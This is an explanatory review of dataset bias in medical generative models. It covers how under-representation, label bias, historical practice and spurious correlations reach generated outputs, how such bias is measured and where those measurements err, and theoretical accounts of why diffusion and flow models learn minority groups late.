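# Dataset bias in the outputs of generative models, and the problem of detecting and measuring it in medical AI

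## What dataset bias is and how it can reach a generated output

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples its developers trained it on. In medicine, language models draft clinical notes, summarise records and advise patients on how urgently a symptom needs attention. Image generators can produce patient education material, invented cases for teaching and pictures that help a doctor explain symptoms (Choi, Chung and Sun, 2026, *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*). Researchers also generate synthetic scans to fill gaps in the training data of other medical AI, and related neural networks turn a scanner's noisy or incomplete signal into a readable picture (image reconstruction).

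Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population or facts that people take it to represent. For example, a register that leaves out patients without insurance is biased, whereas random typing errors in patients' ages are not a bias because they affect all patients alike. Whether the difference appears in a model's output, and how strongly, depends on how the model learns and on several later steps.

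### How a model takes up its training data

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It then adjusts its weights (the numbers that govern its computation) to raise the probability of the actual next token. The trained model generates text by drawing one token after another from the probabilities it assigns.

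A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, a paper on editing chest X-rays, set out the procedure. Training starts from a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε over many steps, so that the image at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and at the last step almost nothing of the original is left. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in xₜ, often with a text description as a second input. To create a new image, the model begins with pure noise and subtracts its estimates step by step.

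In both cases, training fits the model to a probability distribution. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) describes generative models as approximating the distribution of their training data. If 70% of the records on some disease describe women, a perfectly fitted model that samples freely from the distribution it learned will produce women in about 70% of the cases it generates for that disease. The fitting procedure cannot distinguish patterns that reflect medical facts from those that reflect how the records were collected.

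### Four kinds of dataset bias

Under-representation means that a dataset holds too few examples of some group compared with the population it stands for. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes a genetic reference database that included too few people of African ancestry, which led to harmless gene variants being misclassified as causes of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Medical imaging has similar gaps. Queiroz and colleagues surveyed datasets of at least 10,000 images each, about 74 million images in all, and found that large collections from Africa were notably absent. Two of the three largest datasets in their table, with 40 million images between them, list no demographic information, so outsiders cannot tell which groups are under-represented.

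A model may serve a small group badly even when its training data are sampled fairly. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a group making up 5% of the population will supply few examples even to a faithful sample. This scarcity is not dataset bias under the definition above.

Even when a dataset includes a group, its labels and measurements can be biased, meaning that the recorded values are less accurate for that group than for others. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as the diagnosis that goes with a scan. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review on dementia, gives the example of two common tests of memory and thinking designed for Western populations. A person's education, ethnicity and language can affect the score, so a low recorded score may be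 due more to schooling than to disease.

Adding more data with the same biased labels will not remove the bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who improves a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles by adding pictures of women. Her colleague, who uses human ratings to predict whether job candidates are suitable, adds more data on women but sees no change because the ratings themselves put women at a disadvantage.

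Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the two faults on seven datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or switched some of that group's positive labels to negative, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than the fairness literature usually assumes, while wrong labels could do far more, especially when combined with features that reveal a person's group. Their models were classifiers, which sort cases into categories, so the same ranking may not hold for generators.

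Historical practice can be mistaken for medical fact in a dataset, even when every entry is correct. Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, and patients who are not native English speakers, are less likely to receive palliative care and treatment for symptoms, according to *Artificial intelligence for symptom assessment and patient-reported outcomes in neuro-oncology*. Their charts accurately record what clinicians did, but a model trained on those charts to predict what patients need may learn that these patients need less care.

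*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes an early case, in which a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applicants and trained it on its own past admission files. Earlier selectors had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background. The program reproduced this bias, "merely reflecting that already in the system", as the British Medical Journal put it.

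A spurious correlation is a link between two features that appears in the data for reasons irrelevant to the task. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays of the condition often show a drain too. Pérez-García and colleagues found that a diffusion model told to remove the pneumothorax may also remove the drain. *MaskMedPaint* (2024) notes that rulers and pen marks in skin photographs appear more often beside melanomas than beside healthy lesions.

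Zhou (2026) measured this kind of side effect in *Beyond Target Scores*, using an editor to add pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) to real chest X-rays. A separate classifier scored 14 other findings from 0 to 1 throughout the edit. The median change in those scores was 0.46 with no restraint on the other findings, and 0.20 with a constrained version of the editor that added the effusion almost as successfully. The findings most closely associated with effusion in the real images tended to change most. Some of those associations are medically valid, since effusion often accompanies an enlarged heart, and Zhou does not claim that the editor separates these from spurious ones.

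The four kinds overlap in practice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that an unrepresentative sample can create spurious correlations, for example between ethnicity and a disease.

### Where a bias can enter or change

Bias most obviously enters a dataset when the data are collected. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) lists several sources of bias in health records: data collection, clinical coding, the delivery of care, the ordering of tests and billing. The distortions from these sources mix, which makes any one of them hard to isolate or correct.

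The next stage is training, where language models pick up bias quickly. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, one stereotyped and one not ("lazy" Italians against "diligent" ones), and recorded how often the model favoured the stereotype. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data, this score rose fastest within roughly the first 7% of pre-training, the long initial phase on general text. The model also tended to favour the stereotyped sentence more when the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training data. This relation was absent before training began and statistically significant from step 2,000 onward.

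Factors other than the training data can affect bias too. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during a run. Overall bias scores on one benchmark varied by about 4 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19. For video generation, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) reports training data that leaned slightly towards women but two base models that leaned clearly towards men.

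Post-training is the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The evidence on how it affects bias is mixed. Yahia and colleagues saw little overall change in bias after pre-training. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which examined hiring decisions by Olmo models, found that age bias grew significantly during supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and changed little in later stages. The paper cautions against inferring much from one model. The two findings need not conflict, since the first study measured preferences between sentences and the second measured decisions about job applicants. In the video study, tuning towards human preferences appeared to widen the gap between men and women further.

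Sampling is the step at which a finished model produces an output, and its settings can alter a bias with no change to the weights. Diffusion models commonly make two noise estimates at each step, e₀ without the prompt and e₁ with it, and combine them as

e = e₀ + w(e₁ − e₀)

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the model uses the prompted estimate unchanged, while a larger w exaggerates whatever is distinctive about that estimate. Pérez-García and colleagues set w to 15 so that the disease would disappear completely from the edited region. If the training data associate a disease with one sex, a high w can exaggerate that association along with the disease. Language models have comparable settings. If a model gives "she" a probability of 70% and is set to always pick the most likely word, it will write "she" every time.

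The last place bias can enter is the prompt, which includes what the user types and anything the operator adds without the user seeing it, such as a request for diverse people. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) compared methods for balancing skin tones in generated pictures of people at work, with a target of equal shares of light, medium and dark skin. The average error was 0.129 with no intervention. Two methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, raised it to 0.378 and 0.335 because they generated too many dark-skinned people, while a third, Fair Diffusion, lowered it to 0.086. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) also found that rigid diversity rules can overcorrect, and got better results when a language model used the context to decide which attributes to vary.

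Outputs can also become training data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly trained image models on their own outputs. By the fourth generation, the share of male patients had risen from 53% to 70%.

### Reproduction, amplification and over-correction

Suppose that 60% of the people with some disease are women, but women make up 70% of the patients in a model's training records. The records have a dataset bias of 10 percentage points. If the model depicts women 90% of the time when asked for typical patients, it has added another 20 points. This is amplification, in which the outputs show a stronger bias than the training data. If the model depicted women 70% of the time, it would show reproduction, in which the bias is about the same as in the data. Over-correction occurs when an attempt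 to offset a bias moves the outputs past the baseline, here 60%, to the other side.

A baseline is whatever the outputs are compared with. It may be the training data, the real population, or a stated norm such as equal shares for women and men. The same output can pass against one and fail against another:

| Women in the outputs | Baseline: training records (70%) | Baseline: real patients (60%) | Baseline: equal shares (50%) |
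|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | amplification | 30 points too high | 40 points too high |
| 70% | reproduction | 10 points too high | 20 points too high |
| 60% | bias weaker than in the data | accurate | 10 points too high |
| 50% | lean towards women gone | over-correction, 10 points too low | on target |

For a disease that is more common in women, it would be odd to want teaching cases split equally between men and women. For pictures of doctors, it is harder to choose between equal shares and the profession's actual shares. Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, found men in 69% of generated images of eye doctors, while men make up 71% of the profession in Canada and 73% in the United States. The images were slightly closer to parity than the profession is, and so slightly less accurate, and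 Gandhi and colleagues call the two standards "non-interchangeable". The result can also depend on which factual baseline is used. *Generative AI in Medicine* compared generated pictures of doctors in 19 specialties with the current workforce and found too few women in six specialties, but in twelve when the comparison was with doctors now in training.

Generators can also err in opposite directions on the same request. Women make up 27.3% of American specialists in adult critical care. Choi and colleagues generated images of these specialists in mid-2024, and women made up 9.3% of those from Midjourney 6.0, 19.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 78.3% from DALL-E 3. They suggest that adjustments for fairness may explain the DALL-E 3 figure but cannot confirm this, because the developer has not published the mechanism. For the same reason, it is unclear whether Midjourney's low figure reproduces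 an imbalance in its training data or amplifies one.

### Two kinds of opacity

Opacity is the inability to tell why a model gave a particular output. *How the machine thinks*, an article on machine learning in socially important decisions, distinguishes three forms: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and opacity that arises from the algorithms themselves and the scale at which they run. Secrecy and opaque algorithms both make dataset bias harder to measure, and they need different remedies.

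Most AI companies disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items, and the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. On the five items about the properties of training data, such as its size and languages, the average was 15%, and eight companies satisfied none. Companies that publish a model's weights may still disclose little about its data. AI21 Labs released its weights but scored zero on those five items, whereas IBM met all five.

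Full access would not solve the other problem. Developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. What a network has learned is spread across its weights, and no line of code links a particular disease to a particular group. Researchers have tools for examining the computation, but according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), these give only partial explanations, and only of fairly simple processes.

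In the invented example, an auditor may know that 60% of patients are women and find that women make up 90% of the outputs. If the developer withholds the training records, the auditor cannot tell whether the records were 70% women and the model amplified that share, or were 90% women and the model reproduced it. Access to the records would settle this. But if the share was 70%, the records alone would not show which part of the network's computation raised it to 90%.

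## How bias in outputs is measured and how the measurements err

Most measurements of bias in generated outputs follow the same five steps:

1. Researchers choose prompts, such as "a portrait photo of a surgeon" or "write a typical case of lupus".
2. They generate many outputs from each prompt, changing only the random seed.
3. A labeller, which may be a person or another model, decides which group each output depicts.
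4. The researchers compute the share of outputs that depict the group of interest.
5. They compare this share with a baseline.

Generating more outputs reduces random error, but it does not correct for a labeller that misreads pictures or reveal bias that appears only with untested prompts.

### The share and its interval

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, a study of diffusion models, set out the usual estimator. They call an output bias-aligned if it matches the association under study, for example a male surgeon where the training data link surgeons with men. Take N outputs x₁ to x_N from one prompt, and let f(x) be 1 if the labeller judges output x to be bias-aligned and 0 if not. The estimated share is

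ρ̂ = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_N)) / N

The true share ρ is the proportion of bias-aligned outputs the model would produce over an endless run. Because the outputs are independent draws, the number of bias-aligned ones follows a binomial distribution, and Roos and colleagues put a Clopper–Pearson interval around the estimate. For a count of k out of N, the lower limit is the value of ρ at which a count of k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the value at which a count of k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. These intervals contain the true share at least 95% of the time, provided the labels are right.

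### Scoring amplification

To compare outputs with training data, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, use a score that measures how far each lies from an even split. If T is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and G is the percentage in the generated images, then

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Suppose women make up 30% of the training images and 20% of the outputs. The outputs are 30 percentage points from parity and the data are 20, so the score A is 10 points. A positive score means amplification, a score near zero usually means reproduction, and a negative score means the outputs are closer to parity than the data.

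The score A is misleading when the data and the outputs lean toward opposite genders. If women make up 40% of the data and 60% of the outputs, A is zero even though the majority has switched. Seshadri and colleagues exclude such occupations from their analysis, which avoids the false zeros but also removes some of the largest differences between the model's outputs and its data.

Using 50% as the reference point causes a further problem in medicine. If 90% of a disease's patients are women, the training data match, and the outputs show 80% women, the score is −10. This looks like an improvement, but the outputs are less accurate than the training data. For a disease like this, it makes more sense to report the plain differences between the outputs and the training data, and between the outputs and real patients.

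### Errors made by the labeller

Suppose a labeller recognises 95% of the women in a set of pictures (its sensitivity) and 90% of the men (its specificity), and labels 30% of the pictures as women. If π is the true share of women, the apparent share p consists of the women it recognises plus the men it mistakes for women:

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.20 / 0.85 ≈ 23.5%

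In 1,000 pictures, there are about 235 women. The labeller correctly labels 223 of them but also labels 77 men as women, for a total of 300. The errors don't cancel out, because there are many more men to mislabel than women to miss.

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' text.

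Even highly accurate classifiers can need the correction. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had crowd workers label about 9,000 faces from an image generator and found that 64.2% were women. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% put the share at 61.0%, and the correction brought it to 63.8%. A weaker classifier, with an accuracy of 86%, put it at 53.2%, which would have made a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced. The correction brought that estimate to 63.6%. Before correction, the best classifier's error was 5% relative to the true share, while three earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of between 0.3% and 2.4%. Some of those improvements may only reflect labelling error.

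When the labeller errs at the same rates on two sets of images, part of the error cancels out when they are compared. Suppose the labeller in the invented example reports 30% women in the training data and 20% in the outputs. The true shares are 23.5% and 11.8%, so the measured amplification of 10 percentage points understates the true figure of about 11.8. If the error rates differ between the two sets, labeller error can also create a gap where none exists.

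The correction needs its own data, usually a calibration set of outputs labelled by hand. A small set leaves a good deal of doubt because it gives an imprecise estimate of specificity. In the invented example, a specificity of 0.93 would give a true share of 26.1%, and a specificity of 0.87 would give 20.7%. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), which had 48 calibration labels for each of two conditions, the interval for the corrected difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197, so even its direction was uncertain. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes impossible corrected shares, below zero, that arose because specificity was estimated from three labels. The formula also becomes unstable as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, the point at which the labeller is guessing (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*,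 2026).

The interval around a corrected share should therefore include the uncertainty about the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, but many intervals do not. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four ways of building such an interval, including Clopper and Pearson's, and three of them treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for the uncertainty by redrawing the data, the sensitivity and the specificity at random 10,000 times and reporting the range containing the middle 95% of results.

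An interval doesn't account for the error that arises if the labeller behaves differently on the outputs than it did on the calibration set. Teo and colleagues found that their classifiers were about as accurate on real photographs as on generated ones. That is reassuring for faces, but the comparison would need to be repeated for a labeller that reads chest X-rays.

### Race and gender as contested labels

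Sensitivity and specificity can only be calculated against correct labels. A real patient can state their gender, but a generated face belongs to no one, so its gender can only be judged by how people perceive it. Teo and colleagues treat crowd workers' labels as the truth, so their correction recovers the share that such workers would report. They acknowledge that human labels may also be biased.

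Seshadri and colleagues write that sorting people into two genders by appearance has limitations and perpetuates stereotypes. They exclude non-binary people from their analysis because guessing that identity from a face would risk misrepresenting people. They label the images with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to interpret prompts, so a stereotype in CLIP could influence both the pictures and the labels.

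Race is even harder to interpret in medical images. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to check whether synthetic chest X-rays match the race in the prompt. Patients reported the race labels in the data or administrators recorded them, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not treat them as biological facts. The classifier may be picking up traces of the hospital, the scanning protocol or how common a disease is in each group. A high score means that the generator has reproduced features associated with the label in that dataset, whatever their cause.

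When two people label the same pictures separately and nearly always agree, their labels are reproducible but may still be wrong. Both may read short hair as male, for example. Researchers nonetheless often cite such agreement as evidence that labels are sound. Low agreement is more informative, since it means that some labels are wrong or some pictures are ambiguous.

Raw agreement can also be high by chance. If 90% of the pictures show men, two raters who each label a random 90% of them as men will agree 82% of the time on average. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa adjust for this. A study's set-up can also inflate agreement. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form for human labellers displayed the AI judge's verdict, which pulls their answers towards it. Sometimes raters share too few items to measure agreement. Two radiologists rated the realism of the X-rays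 in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, but only 4 of the 92 sets of images went to both.

Many studies discard unclear images before labelling, which can shift the measured gender balance. Seshadri and colleagues keep an image only if it contains a single face and CLIP classifies the gender with at least 90% confidence. Roos and colleagues require a clearly visible face. Suppose a generator produces 500 images of women and 500 of men, and such a filter removes 20% of the women and 5% of the men. Women then make up 46% of the remaining images (400 of 875), although the generator's output was balanced. Reporting how many images the filter removed for each prompt would help readers judge the risk of such a shift.

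### Small samples and smaller subgroups

If a medical language model answers 40 out of 50 questions correctly for some group of patients, its score is 80%, but the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 66% to 90%. The model's true error rate for that group might be one in ten or one in three. With 400 correct out of 500, the interval narrows to about 76% to 83%. With 8 out of 10, it widens to about 44% to 97%.

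Dividing patients by several attributes at once quickly produces small groups. Ibrahim and colleagues divide adult patients into 32 intersections of four age bands, two sexes and four race categories. They started with 62,094 training X-rays, but the rarest intersections contained only 47 to 92 images each, from 26 to 48 patients. Several images of one patient also carry less information than the same number of images of different patients, so a confidence interval calculated as if every image were independent will be too narrow.

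Testing on a small subgroup sample can give a misleading estimate of a classifier's performance. In one example, a diagnostic classifier had an AUROC of 0.878 on 51 X-rays of Asian women aged 60 to 80. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one.) On a separate set of 211 images from the same group, its AUROC was 0.783, which fell outside the smaller set's 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.93. An auditor with only the 51 images would have thought the classifier worked much better for these women than it did.

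Testing many subgroups creates false alarms too. If an auditor tests 32 intersectional subgroups at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences exist, on average one or two will appear significant. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make real gaps in small groups harder to detect.

A generator can supply more outputs, but this takes computing time. Roos and colleagues had 5,990 usable images from Stable Diffusion at 6 denoising steps but only 673 at 250 steps, because computing time rises with the number of steps. The number of real patients limits precision more. If the baseline for an intersection comes from only 40 people, the comparison will be imprecise even with a million generated images.

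### Distances between sets of images

Each group's share of the outputs shows who appears in them, but not whether one group's images are blurrier, less varied or less faithful to real anatomy than another's. To detect those differences, researchers commonly use the Fréchet distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones.

A pretrained network turns each image into a long list of numbers, or features. The researchers then compute the mean M and the covariance C (how the features vary, separately and together) for the real images r and the generated images g. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, give the formula:

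FID = ‖M_r − M_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones have 12 and 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

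Small samples make the measured distance too high. If two sets of 50 images come from the same source, the true distance is zero, but their means will still differ slightly by chance, and squaring makes every difference positive. For one feature with a standard deviation of 1, the expected excess from the means alone is 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. These excesses add up across all the features, and networks commonly produce about 2,000.

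Chong and Forsyth show that the excess is roughly K/N, where N is the number of generated images and K depends on the generator. Comparing generators at the same N can therefore still be unfair. When they trained two copies of one architecture separately, which copy scored better depended on N. They correct for this by computing the distance at several values of N, fitting a straight line against 1/N and reading off the value where 1/N is zero. This works less well for small subgroups. When Ibrahim and colleagues extrapolated from 150 images, they closed only 36% of the gap to the full-sample value.

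The kernel distance provides a check. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two images' features are. The squared distance is the average similarity between pairs of real images, plus the average between pairs of generated images, minus twice the average between a real and a generated image. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) uses an estimator that never compares an image with itself. This makes it unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many samples. Individual estimates can still be far off, and when the true distance is zero some will be negative. *M3-Score* (2026), a set of measures for generated radiology images, rounds negative values up to zero, which adds a very slight upward bias.

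Ibrahim and colleagues computed the Fréchet and kernel distances on identical subsets of chest X-rays. The Fréchet distance was 12.3% higher with 150 images than with 600, and 25.1% higher with 60, whereas the kernel distance showed no consistent drift. An auditor who used only the Fréchet distance could conclude that a generator draws rare groups badly when the only difference is the number of images.

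Ranking subgroups by the kernel distance is also risky. In the same study, intersections that the researchers had removed from the training data scored about 16% better on it than well-represented ones. This may be because real images of a rare group vary less, which would make them easier to match. Ibrahim and colleagues do not conclude that the generators produce better images of unseen groups, and they recommend comparing different generators on the same subgroup at the same sample size.

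Technical choices affect the Fréchet distance as well. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that software libraries resize images differently, which can change the score greatly. The choice of network used to extract image features can also change how generators rank. For images of the retina, Ibrahim and colleagues' own generator ranked first with features from a network trained on everyday photographs, but second with features from one trained on radiology images.

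### Averages that hide subgroup errors

An overall figure can match its baseline perfectly while the model is wrong about everyone. In this invented example, a model generates equal numbers of younger and older patients with some disease:

| Patients | Women among real patients | Women in the outputs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 60% | 40% | 20 points too low |
| 65 and over | 60% | 80% | 20 points too high |
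| All | 60% | 60% | none |

The amplification score can hide errors in the same way. Researchers usually average it over many occupations or diseases, so a score of +10 for one cancels a score of −10 for another. Averaging the absolute values avoids this. In the table, that average is 20 points.

Checking one attribute at a time can also miss bias in how attributes are combined. If a model is asked for 100 patients and produces 50 Black men and 50 white women, half of the patients are women and half are Black, but none are Black women.

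Some measures add a penalty for uneven quality across subgroups. The equity-scaled Fréchet distance is the overall distance plus the average amount by which the subgroups' distances differ from it. Small subgroups have inflated distances, so the penalty partly reflects sample size. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the penalty dominated the intersectional score for their retinal images, and they consider the single-attribute scores more reliable for those images. Publishing the subgroup figures with their sample sizes and intervals, rather than a single score, lets readers see which differences are more than noise.

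### What the choice of prompts and attributes leaves out

Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the result by more than most labelling errors do. When Teo and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo with the face of one person", 22.6% of the images showed women, compared with 54.8% for "a photo with the face of a person". Seshadri and colleagues found that "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. A study that used only one of these attorney prompts could report a narrow interval and still reveal little about how the model depicts attorneys in general. Using several prompts and reporting each separately shows how much the result depends on wording, but only for the wordings tested, which in Seshadri and colleagues' study were all in English.

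The choice of attributes also limits what a study can detect. A study that labels patients only as men or women cannot detect that a model always depicts patients with a disease as thin, or never shows anyone in a wheelchair. Broad categories within an attribute can also hide bias. Ibrahim and colleagues use four race categories, which are White, Black, Asian and a combined category for Hispanic and other patients, so opposite errors for two groups within the combined category would cancel out.

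## Theory of why models reproduce or amplify imbalance

A generative model that fitted its training data perfectly would copy their biases, so it isn't obvious why a model would ever enlarge one. Suppose 66% of the records on some disease describe women, and a language model has to choose between "woman" and "man" after the words "the patient is a". If it gives "woman" the probability q, its average training loss is

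loss = −0.66 × ln q − 0.34 × ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.641, when q is 0.66. A model that exaggerated the women's share to 0.80 would have a loss of 0.694, and further training would move q back towards 0.66. Diffusion training moves a network towards the proportions in its data in the same way.

Any amplification must therefore come from training that falls short of this ideal, or from generation settings that change the learned probabilities. Theorists study training in models simple enough to solve with formulas, while the effect of generation settings can be calculated with arithmetic.

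### The order in which a diffusion model learns classes

Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, analysed how a diffusion model learns from a mix of classes. Their data are a Gaussian mixture, in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. Each point has N coordinates, comparable to the pixels of an image, and the centre is the class's average image. Each class also has a share b of the data and a variance, which measures how much its members differ from one another. The network has two layers, but training changes only the second and leaves the first at its random starting weights, so the researchers can write a formula for the network at every moment of training.

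Part of the analysis concerns generation, in which an image starts as noise and gradually takes on the features of one class. At noise level t, the original image is scaled by e^(−t), and generation runs from a large t down to zero. A class's inference time is the value of t at which the network can first detect the class's centre through the noise. In this model, the network can do so once e^(−2t) × N × b rises to a fixed level, so the inference time is ½ ln(N × b) plus a constant.

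Nicoletti and colleagues separate two cases. Under weak imbalance, each class keeps a fixed share of the data however large N becomes. All classes then have the same inference time, apart from a constant that does not grow with N:

t = ½ ln N

Under strong imbalance, the minority's share shrinks in proportion to N^(−a), where a lies between 0 and 1. Its inference time, again apart from a constant, is

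t = ½ (1 − a) ln N

A lower t means a later point in generation. With N = 10,000 and a = ½, the minority share is 1%. If we ignore the constants, the majority class becomes detectable at t = 4.6, when the image is at 1% of its full strength, and the minority class becomes detectable later, at t = 2.3, when the image is at 10%. A 70/30 split counts as weak imbalance, so both classes emerge at nearly the same time. The boundary between the cases is sharp only in the limit of very large N, so it is not sharp for a real dataset, which has one N and one set of shares.

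A class can also emerge late when its average image has few distinctive features, even if it makes up half of the data. These formulas give the time at which a class emerges, not its share of the outputs. They suggest how a generator might produce too few examples of a small class, but they do not prove that it will.

The rest of the analysis covers training, during which a diffusion model with enough capacity first captures the overall distribution (generalisation) and later reproduces individual training images (memorisation). A model that has memorised all its training data can match the group shares in that data exactly without generating any new patients.

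To find out which classes a network learns and memorises first, Nicoletti and colleagues began with two identical classes and changed one property at a time. They gave one class half the variance of the other, moved its centre 1.5 times as far out, or cut its share of the data to 20%. Variance had the strongest influence on the order. The network learned and memorised the more varied class first, because a varied class gives it a smoother function to fit. Centre position and share mattered less, although a strong imbalance could reverse the order.

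A network learns a scarce class later but memorises it sooner, because there are fewer examples to memorise. Rebalancing the data so that the network learns both classes at the same time therefore moves the times at which it memorises them further apart. Since training stops for both groups at once, the resulting model may copy individual patients from one group and still generate poor images of another.

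Nicoletti and colleagues checked the memorisation result on Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, using a standard image-generating network. They paired sneakers, the least varied class, with each of the nine other classes and trained on 8,000 images per pair. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Bags and coats, which are more varied, reached the memorisation threshold before sneakers. Across the pairs, the gap tended to grow with the variance of the other class.

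This result is encouraging for a theory built on such simple data, but the test did not measure how often each class appeared in the outputs. The theory also uses only averages and variances, while a real diagnosis may cover several subtypes that form separate clusters. It also leaves out text prompts and guidance.

### Why small groups come late

Group size is decisive when groups differ in little else. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) studies flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocities that carry noise to data. In one experiment, the target had three clusters of equal spread that made up 90%, 9% and 1% of the data. The model learned them one after another, in order of size.

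In the linear model, the time needed to learn a cluster is inversely proportional to its share of the data, so the 1% cluster takes 90 times as long as the 90% cluster. The effect was weaker in a small non-linear network, where learning time scaled as the smallest share to the power −0.72, so halving that share multiplied the time by about 1.65 instead of 2. Models trained on handwritten digits showed similar scaling.

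If training stops before the model has learned the smallest cluster, the outputs will lack that cluster even though the data contain it. This is amplification as defined earlier, and it can occur even if the fully trained network would have no flaw. When the clusters were balanced, flow matching recovered all of them.

The result depends on the training objective. Brandon and colleagues also trained models to minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises samples that are unlikely under the target distribution but only weakly penalises missing clusters. Some of those runs lost clusters permanently even when all clusters were equally large. Developers use this objective mainly when they have a formula for the target distribution but no samples from it, so it is less relevant to models trained on patient records.

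Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, explain the delay through gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They split the total loss L into the majority's contribution L₁ and the minority's contribution L₀:

L = L₁ + L₀

Because L averages over all examples, a small group has little influence on the direction of each training step. Bachoc and colleagues call a solution that fits only L₁ a stereotypical predictor, and one that fits L a representative predictor. Let τ be an upper limit on the slope and curvature of L₀, and δ a lower limit on the curvature of L₁ near its solutions. If τ is small enough, the weights of each representative predictor are within 4τ/δ of those of a stereotypical predictor. Almost everywhere except near stereotypical predictors, a step that lowers L also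 lowers L₁. Minority examples redirect training only close to a stereotypical predictor, where the slopes are small and progress is slow.

Their simplest example has a single weight x. The majority's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the minority's is 0.01 × (x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. The total loss is lowest at about 0.0099. If x starts at −2 and each step is 0.01 times the slope, x takes about 525 steps to reach the majority's optimum at 0, and about 227 more to cover 90% of the remaining distance to the total's minimum. Even then, x is far from the minority's optimum, because one weight has to fit both groups. A large network has enough weights to fit both, but it may still take a long time.

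Bachoc and colleagues measured how long a network of about 11 million weights took to move from the stereotypical solution to the representative one. The network was trained on a two-class image set in which the minority class made up about 3% of the images. The move took 469 epochs, or passes through the data, even though the two solutions differed by only 0.6% of the overall size of the weights.

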